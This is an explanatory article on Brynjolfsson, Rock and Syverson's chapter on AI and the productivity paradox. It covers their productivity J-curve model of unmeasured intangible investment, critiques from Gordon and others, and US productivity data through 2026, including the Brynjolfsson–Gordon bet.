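# "Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox": Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's forecast of delayed productivity gains

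## The productivity puzzle of 2017 and the case for delayed gains

*Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019) is a chapter by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, both then at MIT, and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago. They wrote it in 2017 for a conference volume of the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US network of academic economists. They asked why productivity growth had slowed across the rich world while AI was advancing so quickly. They argued that a technology this broad raises productivity only after firms have spent years reorganizing around it. On that view, the weak figures of 2017 were not evidence against AI, and faster growth could follow.

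Labor productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The headline US figure covers the nonfarm business sector, about three quarters of GDP. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that measured growth in labor and capital does not explain. Suppose output grows 3 percent in one year, hours 1 percent and the capital stock 3 percent, and that two thirds of income goes to labor and one third to capital. Labor productivity has grown 2 percent. The weighted growth of the inputs is about 1.7 percent, so TFP has grown about 1.3 percent. The other 0.7 points of labor productivity growth come from the increase in capital per hour worked. Economists also call TFP the Solow residual, after Robert Solow. Because it is what remains after the subtraction, it includes measurement errors as well as real progress.

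### The slowdown and the optimism

US labor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2016. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at the earlier rate, compared with about 54 at the later one. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had data for 29 other economies, and growth slowed in 28 of them. Their average fell from 2.3 to 1.1 percent. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009 to exclude the financial crisis, 28 of the 30 countries still showed a slowdown. By 2017 the Congressional Budget Office had cut its ten-year forecast for US productivity growth from 1.8 to 1.5 percent a year, which implies that annual GDP would be almost $600 billion lower after a decade.

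Meanwhile machine learning, in which a program infers rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, was improving fast. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the error rate of the best systems fell from over 30 percent in 2010 to under 5 percent in 2016, roughly the human rate, and then to 2.2 percent in 2017. The error rate on a standard speech recognition test fell from 8.5 to 5.5 percent in one year. Investors had noticed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index more than doubled between 2012 and 2017, and investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016.

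Economists had seen a similar puzzle before. In 1987 Solow wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014, *Return of the Solow Paradox?*). The remark became known as the Solow paradox. US productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which many economists took as the paradox's resolution, but then it slowed again.

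### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider four ways to reconcile high hopes for AI with weak productivity growth. The simplest is that the hopes are false, and the technology will matter in a few sectors without ever moving aggregate productivity much. They grant that such hopes have been false before, including for AI. In 1967 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be "substantially" solved within a generation. They reject three of the four explanations, and their case against this one is the weakest. It rests on rough estimates of what existing technology could do and on the fact that informed people were betting money and time on it.

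Mismeasurement would mean that the gains are already here and statisticians miss them. Smartphones and social networks take up hours of people's days and cost little, so they barely register in GDP. The trouble is that earlier inventions also brought benefits that GDP left out. To explain a slowdown, the omissions must have grown, and by a great deal. Syverson (2018) ran through the checks in a set of slides. Researchers' estimates of the unpriced benefit from the web come out too small to fill the hole, and if the missing output did exist, the industries connected with information technology (IT) would have to be enormous. (The three economists do believe that statisticians miss something else, namely firms' investment in reorganizing themselves, and the productivity J-curve is their model of that error.)

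A third possibility is that the gains are real but a few firms capture them, and others waste resources fighting over them. Two of the most profitable uses of AI in 2017 were targeting online advertisements and automated trading, where one party's gain is often another's loss. The gaps in productivity and profit margins between leading and average firms in the same industry had also widened, which indirectly supports this explanation. But gains can be unequal without being wasted, and the waste would have to be very large to cancel out a visible rise in average productivity.

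That leaves implementation lags, the time between a technology's arrival and its measurable effect on the economy. Firms need time to build up enough of the new equipment to affect the economy as a whole. They also need to make complementary investments in the skills, processes and organization that a new technology requires before it pays off. Much of this spending creates intangible capital, which consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, data and redesigned business processes. The delay should be longest for a general purpose technology, one that is used widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions.

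Brynjolfsson and colleagues rank lags first because this explanation lets both halves of the paradox be true. Productivity statistics measure past performance, so they should differ from investors' expectations of the future in a period of rapid change. The false hopes and mismeasurement explanations each require one side to be mistaken. Reconciling the two sides makes the lag explanation attractive, but it isn't evidence for it, since one side may be wrong. The evidence has to come from four further claims, which vary in strength.

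### Does slow growth predict slow growth?

A decade of slow productivity growth gives little reason to expect another. Using US data from 1948 to 2016, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson regressed average growth over ten years on average growth over the previous ten. For labor productivity, the coefficient is 0.0857, with a standard error of 0.177. One extra point of annual growth in one decade is thus associated with less than a tenth of a point more in the next, and the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Growth in the previous decade accounts for only 0.9 percent of the variation (R² = 0.009). With the constant of 1.949, the forecast for the following decade is about 2.1 percent a year after growth of 1.3 percent, and about 2.2 percent after growth of 2.8 percent. The regression results for total factor productivity (TFP) are similar.

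The regression's 50 observations are overlapping ten-year averages, each starting a year after the last, so neighbors share nine of their ten years. The whole period contains fewer than seven separate decades. The standard error of 0.177 allows for correlation between errors only one year apart. It rises to 0.278 in the appendix, where the economists allow for ten. A conventional 95 percent interval then runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.63. At the top of that range, more than half of a bad decade's shortfall would carry over into the next. The data are therefore too imprecise to show how persistent productivity growth is, which is a weaker conclusion than the chapter's statement that past growth is "barely predictive at all."

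Longer records are less favorable to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's argument. In *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018), Robert Gordon, a Northwestern University economist and the best-known pessimist in this debate, puts growth in output per hour for the whole US economy at 2.8 percent a year over 1920–1970, 1.75 percent over 1970–2006 and 1.0 percent over 2006–2016. The fifty years of fast growth suggest that growth can settle at a level for a long time. Still, the three economists only need to show here that slow growth does not rule out faster growth later, and their regression is good enough for that, though a case for expecting faster growth has to come from the technology.

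### Adding up existing technologies

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson first calculate the potential productivity gain from driverless vehicles. In 2016, about 3.5 million people in US private industry drove for a living, out of 122 million private nonfarm workers. If autonomous vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same driving work, the economy could produce the same output with 120 million workers. Labor productivity would rise 1.7 percent (122/120 = 1.017), adding 0.17 percentage points to annual growth if spread over ten years.

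Call centers employed about 2.2 million people in 2015. If AI answered enough routine questions to cut that number by 60 percent (1.3 million workers), labor productivity would rise by about 1 percent, or 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade.

These two examples are deliberately unambitious, and neither requires a scientific breakthrough. But together they would add less than 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which had slowed by 1.5 points. Restoring the growth of 1995–2004 would take at least five such pairs in the same decade. Some of the other examples are much smaller than they sound. Google DeepMind used neural networks to cut the energy for cooling a data center by 40 percent, but cooling all US data centers cost about $2 billion a year, so the same saving at all of them would be worth $800 million in an economy of some $18 trillion. Broader support comes from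 a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that existing technology could automate about 45 percent of the activities people are paid for, though McKinsey's researchers added that the pace would depend on cost, regulation and public acceptance.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues themselves raise a serious difficulty in a footnote. If AI makes trucking very cheap and people want only a little more of it, they will spend less of their income on trucking and more on things like nursing care or restaurant meals, where productivity grows slowly. The improving sector then shrinks as a share of the economy, and average productivity growth slows. William Baumol and William Bowen described this mechanism in a 1966 study of the performing arts. Its effect depends on how strongly demand responds to price in the affected industries, which the three economists say is unclear. The 1.7 percent estimate also leaves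 displaced drivers out of the count of workers. In practice most would find other work, and if that work produced less than the average job, the gain would be smaller.

Gordon questions the premise about drivers more directly, arguing that delivery drivers also unload parcels and carry them to the porch, which a self-driving truck does not do. He reports playing a game of "find the robot" in shops, hotels and hospitals and never finding one.

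### Is AI a general purpose technology?

Single applications would matter less if AI were a general purpose technology like steam power or electricity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the criteria of Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who said such a technology must be pervasive, improve over time and lead to complementary innovations. Machine learning seems pervasive because so many tasks involve prediction, from diagnosing a disease to steering a car. It improves as data and computing power grow, and what one machine learns can be copied to others, so only one self-driving car has to encounter an unusual situation for the whole fleet to learn from it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite machine vision as a source of complementary innovations. Its errors in spotting pedestrians had fallen from one in 30 video frames to about one in 30 million, which made driverless cars a realistic prospect,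 and these could change retailing, parking and insurance.

The heading of this part of the chapter calls AI a general purpose technology, but the text calls it only a "candidate" with the potential to pass each test, which was about as much as anyone could know in 2017. The label may also be applied too easily. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) worried that the concept was "getting out of hand" as lists of such technologies grew to include lasers and the factory system.

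Gordon accepts that computers transformed business but holds that the transformation is over. By 2006 offices had gone from typewriters, card catalogs and paper forms to personal computers and the internet. A firm can make that change only once, so he regards the faster productivity growth of 1995–2004 as a one-off. Electricity and the combustion engine gave the United States five decades of fast growth because they changed nearly everything, while computers left construction, education and health care largely as they were. He also notes that new ideas were taking more research effort. Keeping up the regular doubling of chip density, for example, took 15 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, had already forecast labor productivity growth of 1.3 percent a year for the 25 to 40 years after 2007.

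Gordon considers AI part of that same mature wave. He counts automated phone menus and Amazon's book recommendations as AI, and says they have been replacing workers for two decades with an "evolutionary" effect. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about whether machine learning is a late refinement of the computer or a new technology with its own course of development. If it is a late refinement, its best years are behind it, but if it is new, what happened to productivity after 2004 has little bearing on it. Falling error rates favor the second view, at least for perception, though they can't show how much of the economy depends on perception.

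Gordon's tables also show that the revival of 1996–2006 happened only in the United States, which is awkward for the argument that gains are delayed. In Western Europe, productivity growth fell from 2.7 percent a year in 1970–1996 to 1.5 percent in 1996–2006 and 0.55 percent in the decade after, although European firms could buy the same computers. Gordon says the reasons are not well understood. A believer in lags could answer that European firms were slower to reorganize, but in that case the arrival of a general purpose technology is little guarantee of faster productivity growth.

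### The long wait for electricity and computers

The most developed part of the argument is the historical comparison with electrification. At least half of US factories still had no electricity in 1919, about thirty years after the shift to modern alternating current began. David and Wright explain the delay. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Factories that electrified early mostly used "group drive," in which a motor turned a section of shafting for several machines at once. This saved some power but changed little else. The large gains came with "unit drive," which gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in light single-story buildings, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. But this required a new plant, and scrapping an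 old one that still worked did not pay. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 percent in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over those ten years, TFP in manufacturing grew more than 5 percent a year, after three decades below 1 percent.

Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed it, and after 1920 the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright attribute the surge to electrification and higher wages together, since employers with expensive labor had reason to use it better.

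Computers were slow to raise productivity partly because businesses had few of them at first. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the invention of the integrated circuit. Ten years earlier, the share was half as large. Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999) lists among the common explanations that computers were not "everywhere" in any sense that mattered to the economy. The rest of the delay came from the time firms needed to reorganize. Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found in 2003 that the productivity benefits of a firm's IT investment were small after one year and grew to a peak after about seven. Firms that installed large planning systems typically spent several times as much on training and redesigning processes as on the hardware and software.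 Online shopping took even longer to grow. It was widely discussed in the late 1990s, when it made up 0.2 percent of US retail sales, and two decades later it was approaching 10 percent.

Evidence from manufacturing weakens the computer precedent. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 387 US manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009 and found that productivity rose much faster in those that spent heavily on computers, but almost all of the difference came from industries that made computers. Among the 359 that only used them, heavy users gained an advantage of a few percentage points at most in the late 1990s, and it had disappeared by 2009. Heavy users' output also fell relative to that of other industries, although lower production costs should have made it rise. The gains may have come in services, which these data do not cover, but a seven-year lag cannot explain why the advantage in manufacturing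 appeared and then disappeared.

The comparison most relevant to the forecast is between US labor productivity growth from 1890 to 1940, the era of electric motors and combustion engines, and growth since 1970. Syverson (2013) introduced it in *Will History Repeat Itself?*, and the 2019 chapter updates it. In both periods, growth was slow for about 25 years, sped up for a decade (1915–1924 and 1995–2004), and then slowed again. In the earlier period it then recovered, to 2.7 percent a year from 1933 to 1940. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say this is "no guarantee" of a repeat, but they take it to show that a general purpose technology can deliver its gains in more than one wave, a direct reply to Gordon's view that the gains were a one-off.

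The era of electric motors is only one precedent, though, and its second wave of productivity growth began at the bottom of the Great Depression, when some rebound was likely even without electric motors. The modern lull had also outlasted the earlier one, reaching twelve years by 2016, compared with eight years from 1924 to 1932.

A deeper problem with all of these histories is that economists study electricity and the computer because they succeeded. The chapter also lists technologies that did not live up to their early promise, including fusion, supersonic passenger jets and nuclear power that was going to be too cheap to meter. In their early years, these too had confident backers and no visible effect on national productivity. Since slow successes and false hopes look the same at that stage, finding the pattern in AI in 2017 was little evidence of which one AI would be. The three economists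 also acknowledge that most attempts at reorganization on this scale fail.

The chapter also sets no date for the gains. Chicago Booth, Syverson's business school, describes the argument in *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, which gives the wait as 25 years for the electric motor and nearly 50 for steam. With lags that long, another decade of poor productivity figures would not have refuted the forecast. Brynjolfsson accepted a deadline only later, when he made a bet with Gordon.

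## The productivity J-curve and unmeasured investment

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also explain why preparing for a new technology could lower measured productivity growth at first, rather than only delay the gains. Firms move workers and equipment from making goods to building intangible capital. Statisticians count the workers and equipment as inputs but leave much of what they build out of output, so productivity seems to weaken. Years later, the new assets help to make goods that statisticians do count, and productivity seems to surge. The three economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, an analogy they credit to the economist Larry Summers. The term comes from international trade, where a fall in a country's currency tends to worsen the trade balance before improving it, because import prices rise at once and trade volumes take longer to adjust.

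### A real dip or a statistical one

People also use "J-curve" for a real fall in a firm's output while it reorganizes. Staff get less done per hour because they are still learning the new system and the old routines no longer work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), for example, places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of a J-curve because teams adopted the tools before they had good ways of specifying and checking the code. The 2019 chapter also allows for such losses, noting that manufacturers may need more labor per driverless vehicle in the early years, as they learn, but its equations describe only the statistical error.

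Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves ten of them from filling orders to redesigning the ordering system, and its sales and measured productivity both fall 10 percent. If the new system is worth what the firm gave up to build it, total output has not fallen and the statistics are wrong. They are right if the firm abandons the project, because those ten people then produced nothing of value. The J-curve model assumes that hidden assets are worth what they cost. This can be true on average even if most reorganizations fail, provided the successes are valuable enough, but optimists and pessimists disagree about whether it is.

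### Deriving the error

The model starts from everything the economy produces, measured or not:

Y + zI₂ = f(A, K₁, K₂, L)

Y is measured output. I₂ is the quantity of unmeasured capital that firms build in a year, and z is its price. The function f on the right gives the output that firms produce from ordinary capital (K₁), the existing stock of unmeasured capital (K₂) and labor (L) at a given level of TFP (A).

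When an input grows a little, output rises by that increase times what one extra unit contributes. In competitive markets, this contribution equals the input's price: the wage w for labor, and the yearly rental prices r₁ and r₂ for the two kinds of capital. Statisticians observe only Y, K₁ and L. Writing g( ) for a growth rate, they calculate the Solow residual as

Ŝ = g(Y) − (r₁K₁/Y)·g(K₁) − (wL/Y)·g(L)

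The true residual, S*, also subtracts the contribution of hidden capital and adds the growth in hidden production:

S* = Ŝ − (r₂K₂/Y)·g(K₂) + (zI₂/Y)·g(I₂)

Rearranging gives the error in measured TFP growth:

Ŝ − S* = (r₂K₂/Y)·g(K₂) − (zI₂/Y)·g(I₂)

An amount multiplied by its growth rate equals its change. The error is therefore the year's increase in earnings from hidden capital minus the year's increase in the value of hidden investment, both as shares of measured output.

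In the investment phase, firms quickly raise their unmeasured investment from almost nothing, while the stock of unmeasured capital is still too small to earn much. The missing output outweighs the missing input, so measured productivity growth is too low. In the harvest phase, investment levels off and then declines, but the stock is still growing and its earnings are counted as TFP growth, so measured growth is too high. Once investment and the stock both stop changing, the error in growth disappears, however large the unmeasured assets are.

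The chapter's appendix illustrates this with an invented economy in which z = 0.3 and r₂ = 0.12. The errors below are calculated from the appendix's figures, in percentage points of annual growth. The "formula" column uses each year's shares and growth rates. The last column uses the change in units since the previous year, divided by the previous year's output.

| Year | Hidden investment | Hidden stock | Measured output | Error, formula | Error, from changes in units |
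|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 10,500 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 | 11,025 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 160 | 265 | 11,576 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 5 | 250 | 735 | 12,763 | +0.28 | +0.17 |
| 7 | 140 | 1,095 | 14,071 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,275 | 17,959 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Both columns follow a J-curve, but the early dip is far shallower in the last one. The formula is exact only for small changes, and in year 1 hidden investment jumps from 1 unit to 15. Multiplying this 1,400 percent growth by the year-end share gives 63 units of missing output (0.3 × 15 × 14), but the value of hidden investment rose by only 4.2 units (0.3 × 14) in an economy of about 10,000. The later overstatement is large partly because the hidden assets are so profitable. A unit that costs 0.3 to build earns 0.12 a year, so it recovers its cost in two and a half years. The example shows how the sign changes,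 but its magnitudes are not meaningful.

The chapter also gives driverless vehicles as a real example. The Brookings Institution estimated that companies invested over $80 billion in them from 2014 to 2017, but consumers had adopted hardly any. The investment was 0.44 percent of one year's GDP, spread over three years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if all of it paid for labor, it lowered measured labor productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This holds only if annual spending kept rising, because constant spending lowers the level of productivity once and doesn't affect growth after that. If spending rose from zero by equal amounts each year, the effect would be 0.07 points a year, close to the chapter's figure.

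### Inferring hidden assets from share prices

To apply the model, economists need to know how much hidden investment there is. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from firms' market values in *The Productivity J-Curve* (working paper 2018, journal article 2021), because investors should value everything a firm owns, whether or not it appears in the accounts. If firms with an extra $1 of computers are typically worth an extra $10, the other $9 presumably reflects things that came with the computers, such as trained staff and redesigned processes. The $9 also includes adjustment costs, the output that a competitor would lose by trying to install the same equipment quickly.

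The three economists studied research and development (R&D) using data on US listed firms from 1961 to 2017. Each dollar of total assets was associated with about $1.02 of market value, and each dollar of accumulated R&D with about $2.90. The R&D figure fell to about $2.00 once they allowed for firms' accumulated spending on sales and administration, a rough stand-in for organizational capital. So the hidden assets connected with R&D were substantial, but correcting for them hardly changed TFP growth. Firms had invested in R&D at a steady pace for decades, so the missing output and missing input nearly canceled out.

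Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no comparable firm-level data for software and computer hardware, so they assumed $10 of market value for each dollar invested, based on a 2002 study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang. That study estimated $11.80 for computer capital, with a standard error of about $4. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore roughly $4 to $20, so the size of the correction is very uncertain.

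Under the $10 assumption, software made the largest difference. Counting the assets connected with it raised the level of TFP at the start of 2017 to 18.2 percent above the official one. Official figures understated annual growth by almost nothing in 2010, but by 0.86 percentage points by the end of 2016. For hardware, the adjusted level was only 4.4 percent higher, and investment had slowed so much that official figures were overstating growth by about 0.2 percentage points. Hardware had apparently reached the harvest phase, while software was still in an investment phase that began in the 1990s.

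Taking R&D, software and hardware together, Brynjolfsson and colleagues first estimated that true TFP was 22 percent above the official level at the end of 2017. They later lowered the estimate to 15.9 percent, the figure in the 2021 article. Either estimate implies that US firms had built trillions of dollars' worth of assets that the national accounts left out.

AI contributed little of the unmeasured investment. Companies invested only $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016, according to McKinsey. GDP grew 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a shortfall worth $107 billion in 2017. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson calculate in their working paper that for AI to explain this shortfall, each dollar of visible AI investment would have needed $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They consider this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when AI investment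 was several times smaller.

The test is too easy even for the later years. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while it is rising. To hold growth down by 0.55 points for eight years, it would have to rise by 0.55 percent of GDP every year. By the end it would exceed 4 percent of GDP, or about $850 billion a year, even before counting what the hidden assets earn.

### Does the correction explain the slowdown?

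Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's own estimates show that unmeasured investment does not explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. In the revised estimates, the gap between true and official TFP grew from 11.3 percent at the end of 2004 to 15.9 percent at the end of 2017. That adds about 0.3 points a year to TFP growth, but official growth was 1.23 points lower than in the previous decade. The correction also raises growth before the slowdown, and by more. In the 2018 version, it lifts annual growth from 1.63 to 2.53 percent for 1995–2004, but only from 0.40 to 0.85 percent for 2005–2017, which widens the slowdown to 1.68 points. To remove the slowdown, the correction after 2004 would have to be about 2.1 points a year, nearly five times the estimate.

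Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that they assumed the same $10 for the whole period and that a higher figure for recent years would make the recent understatement larger, but they offer no evidence that the figure rose. The J-curve may well describe a real flaw in the statistics, but it can't explain why growth slowed after 2004. The simpler claim that a new technology takes a long time to pay off still stands.

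Newer estimates are more favorable to the theory, at least for the United States. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found that software caused official figures to understate US TFP growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, about twice the 2021 article's peak for the same years. With R&D and organizational capital included, the understatement reached 1.6 points in 2019. An error of that size would account for much of the weakness of the late 2010s. But the data begin in 2006, so they can't show whether the error was smaller during the years of fast growth before the slowdown.

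Bounfour and colleagues also estimated most of each firm's software instead of observing it directly. They multiplied the firm's total assets by software's share of its industry's assets, then added a small allowance for subscriptions. Two firms of the same size in the same industry therefore get similar estimates, even if one hardly uses software.

The results for the other four countries are harder to reconcile with the theory. In Germany and Britain, the software error was below 0.4 points for most of the period, and in France and Japan there was hardly any. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms use software developed in the United States and have avoided costly reorganization. That may be right, but productivity growth slowed in those countries as well. If they had little hidden investment, something else slowed their growth, and it may have slowed American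 growth too.

### What would count against the theory?

The J-curve theory can fit almost any series of productivity figures, because it attributes slow growth to investment and fast growth to the returns on that investment. It also doesn't limit how long each phase can last, since software was still in its investment phase after more than two decades. Evidence that seems to support the theory often fits rival explanations equally well. For example, van Ark (2024) found a relatively strong slowdown in labor productivity growth in the industries that rely most on intangible capital, especially in Britain and the United States. Unmeasured investment would produce that pattern, but so would declining returns on intangible capital.

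The estimation carries some of this risk too. In several cases, Bounfour and colleagues found that investors valued a dollar of software or R&D at less than a dollar, which on its face means that no hidden assets came with it. They treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. They report that their conclusions hold if they instead assume no hidden assets in those cases, but a less careful study could remove contrary evidence this way without anyone noticing.

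The theory makes testable predictions if researchers measure hidden investment independently, before the gains are due. It assumes the assets are worth what they cost, so the amount invested roughly limits the eventual gains. If hidden investment levels off and measured TFP growth still hasn't picked up several years later, most of the money was probably wasted. Measured growth should also slow first and recover first in the industries that invested most heavily early on. An acceleration led by industries that had spent little on AI or on reorganizing around it would need another explanation.

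Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in the working paper that a technology does not qualify as a general purpose technology at a given time if investment in it creates no economically significant intangible assets. The weakness of this test is its reliance on share prices. Their year-by-year estimates for R&D rose and fell with the stock market, so a bubble in AI shares would look like a large amount of hidden AI assets.

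The J-curve's most important prediction for the 2020s is that measured productivity growth should be too low while hidden investment is rising steeply. If official productivity growth accelerates during such a boom, the cause can't be that the same investment is now inflating the figures. Earlier investment in software could be inflating them, or AI could be raising output directly with little reorganization. The second explanation would be good news for the economy but would count against the J-curve as an account of AI. Brynjolfsson's claim in 2026 that the harvest phase had begun, in which earlier hidden investment raises measured productivity growth, therefore depends on how fast hidden investment was growing at the time.

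### Estimates of unmeasured AI investment in 2026

Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly double. Statisticians already count data centers and servers as investment, but the J-curve concerns the training, data and reorganization that go with them.

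Recent attempts to improve the statistics mostly measure things other than what firms spend on reorganizing around AI, and none of the figures below estimates that spending. Feedbagel's *Measuring the AI Economy* summarizes estimates that US spending on computing for AI grew over 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output grew over 2,000 percent a year after adjusting for quality. The difference comes mainly from the falling price of a given level of AI performance. *Where is AI in GDP statistics*, from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, proposes a separate "AI GDP" to track the sector. Brookings' *Counting AI* focuses on free chatbots and on AI features that companies add to existing software at no extra charge, which save people time without raising measured output. This concern is closer to the mismeasurement explanation that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson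 rejected in 2017 than to their J-curve.

The size of the measurement error depends heavily on the unknown ratio of hidden investment to AI spending. Suppose the five firms' spending did rise by $380 billion in 2026, and each extra dollar came with a dollar of extra hidden investment somewhere in the US economy. With GDP of about $30 trillion, measured growth that year would be more than a percentage point too low, before allowing for what earlier hidden assets earned. At ten cents of hidden investment per dollar, the error would be barely noticeable. At nine dollars, the ratio assumed for computers, hidden investment would have to rise by $3.4 trillion in a single year, over a tenth of GDP, which is not credible. The 2019 chapter nevertheless suggested that the ratio for AI could be as high as it had been for computers, or higher. Data center spending is probably the wrong base for such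 a ratio, because the firms that sell AI build the data centers, while most of the retraining and reorganization falls to their customers, who may not start until years later.

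## US productivity figures since the forecast

The 2019 chapter forecast no particular growth rate, so it can't be checked against a single number. It argued that US productivity growth would pick up, that AI would be the cause, and that lags in putting AI to use explain why growth had been weak. One of these claims can be right while the others are wrong. Growth has picked up, but there is much less evidence that AI caused this, and the claim about lags is the hardest to test.

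### The official record

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* release of November 5, 2026, labor productivity in the nonfarm business sector grew 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. It grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from late 2007 to late 2019. Output per hour is therefore about 16 percent higher than before the pandemic, and about 5 percent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 1.5 percent.

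Productivity growth has recovered to 2.2 percent, its average since 1947, but is still below the 2.8 percent of 1995–2004. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson's regression predicted about 2.1 percent without using any information about technology. The pickup supports their point that one slow decade doesn't predict another, but an economist could have forecast it without considering AI.

The estimates also change a lot after publication. In early 2025 the official figure for 2024 was 2.7 percent, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), and it is now half a point higher. For the first quarter of 2026, the Bureau first published an annual rate of 0.8 percent, which it cut to 0.3 percent in June, according to Quartz (2026), and has since raised to 1.4 percent. It plans to publish revised third-quarter figures on December 8. The annual rate for that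 quarter is now 3.6 percent, and revising it by a full point would change the average since 2019 by less than 0.04 points.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics also divides labor productivity growth into contributions from capital per hour worked, total factor productivity (TFP), and changes in the workforce's makeup by age, education and sex. The figures below, in percent or percentage points a year, come from its March 2026 release, *Total Factor Productivity*.

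| Period | Labor productivity | Capital per hour | Workforce | TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

TFP growth accounts for more than half of the improvement on 2007–2019, which gives some support to the view that technology is responsible. But TFP growth nearly halved in 2025. These figures predate the September revision of output, which raised output growth for 2024 and 2025, so the Bureau's next TFP estimates may be slightly higher.

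### The bet with Robert Gordon

Brynjolfsson's bet with Gordon sets a growth rate and a deadline, which the chapter does not. Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher and frequent co-author of Brynjolfsson's, quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson wins if private nonfarm business productivity growth averages "over 1.8 percent per year" from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to GiveWell charities, according to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021). Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. He told Marketplace in 2025 that he was still skeptical but would be happy for AI to surprise him.

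Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Ten years of growth at 1.8 percent would multiply output per hour by 1.018¹⁰, or 1.195. In the 6.75 years from the last quarter of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, growth of 2.2 percent a year has already multiplied it by 1.022^6.75, or 1.158. The growth rate that would produce an exact tie over the remaining 13 quarters (3.25 years) is

(1.195 / 1.158)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 0.0097

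or just under 1 percent a year. If growth fell all the way back to Gordon's 1.1 percent, Brynjolfsson would still win narrowly, with an average of about 1.84 percent for the decade.

This sum includes growth during the first quarter of 2020. The terms could also mean growth from that quarter's level, which was lower because the pandemic had begun. FloorDaily's *Productivity Slid 0.9% in Q1* (2020) reports the official June 2020 estimate that productivity fell at an annual rate of 0.9 percent that quarter. The tie comes at about 0.8 percent a year if growth is measured from this lower level, over one fewer quarter. Either starting point is close enough to the eve of the pandemic for most of the large swings of 2020–2022 to cancel out.

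In August 2026, fourteen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning the bet, which looks low given this arithmetic. A recession or a large downward revision could still make him lose. The terms don't mention AI, and the 1.8 percent threshold is below the postwar average, so he could win because productivity growth returned to normal for reasons that neither man had in mind.

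### The harvest-phase claim

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson made a stronger claim in the *Financial Times*, writing that the United States was "transitioning out of this investment phase into a harvest phase" (quoted in Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the previous decade's 1.4 percent. He cited two figures: statisticians had just cut their estimate of 2025 job growth by about 403,000, while GDP seemed to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. The economy was apparently producing as much as previously thought with fewer workers.

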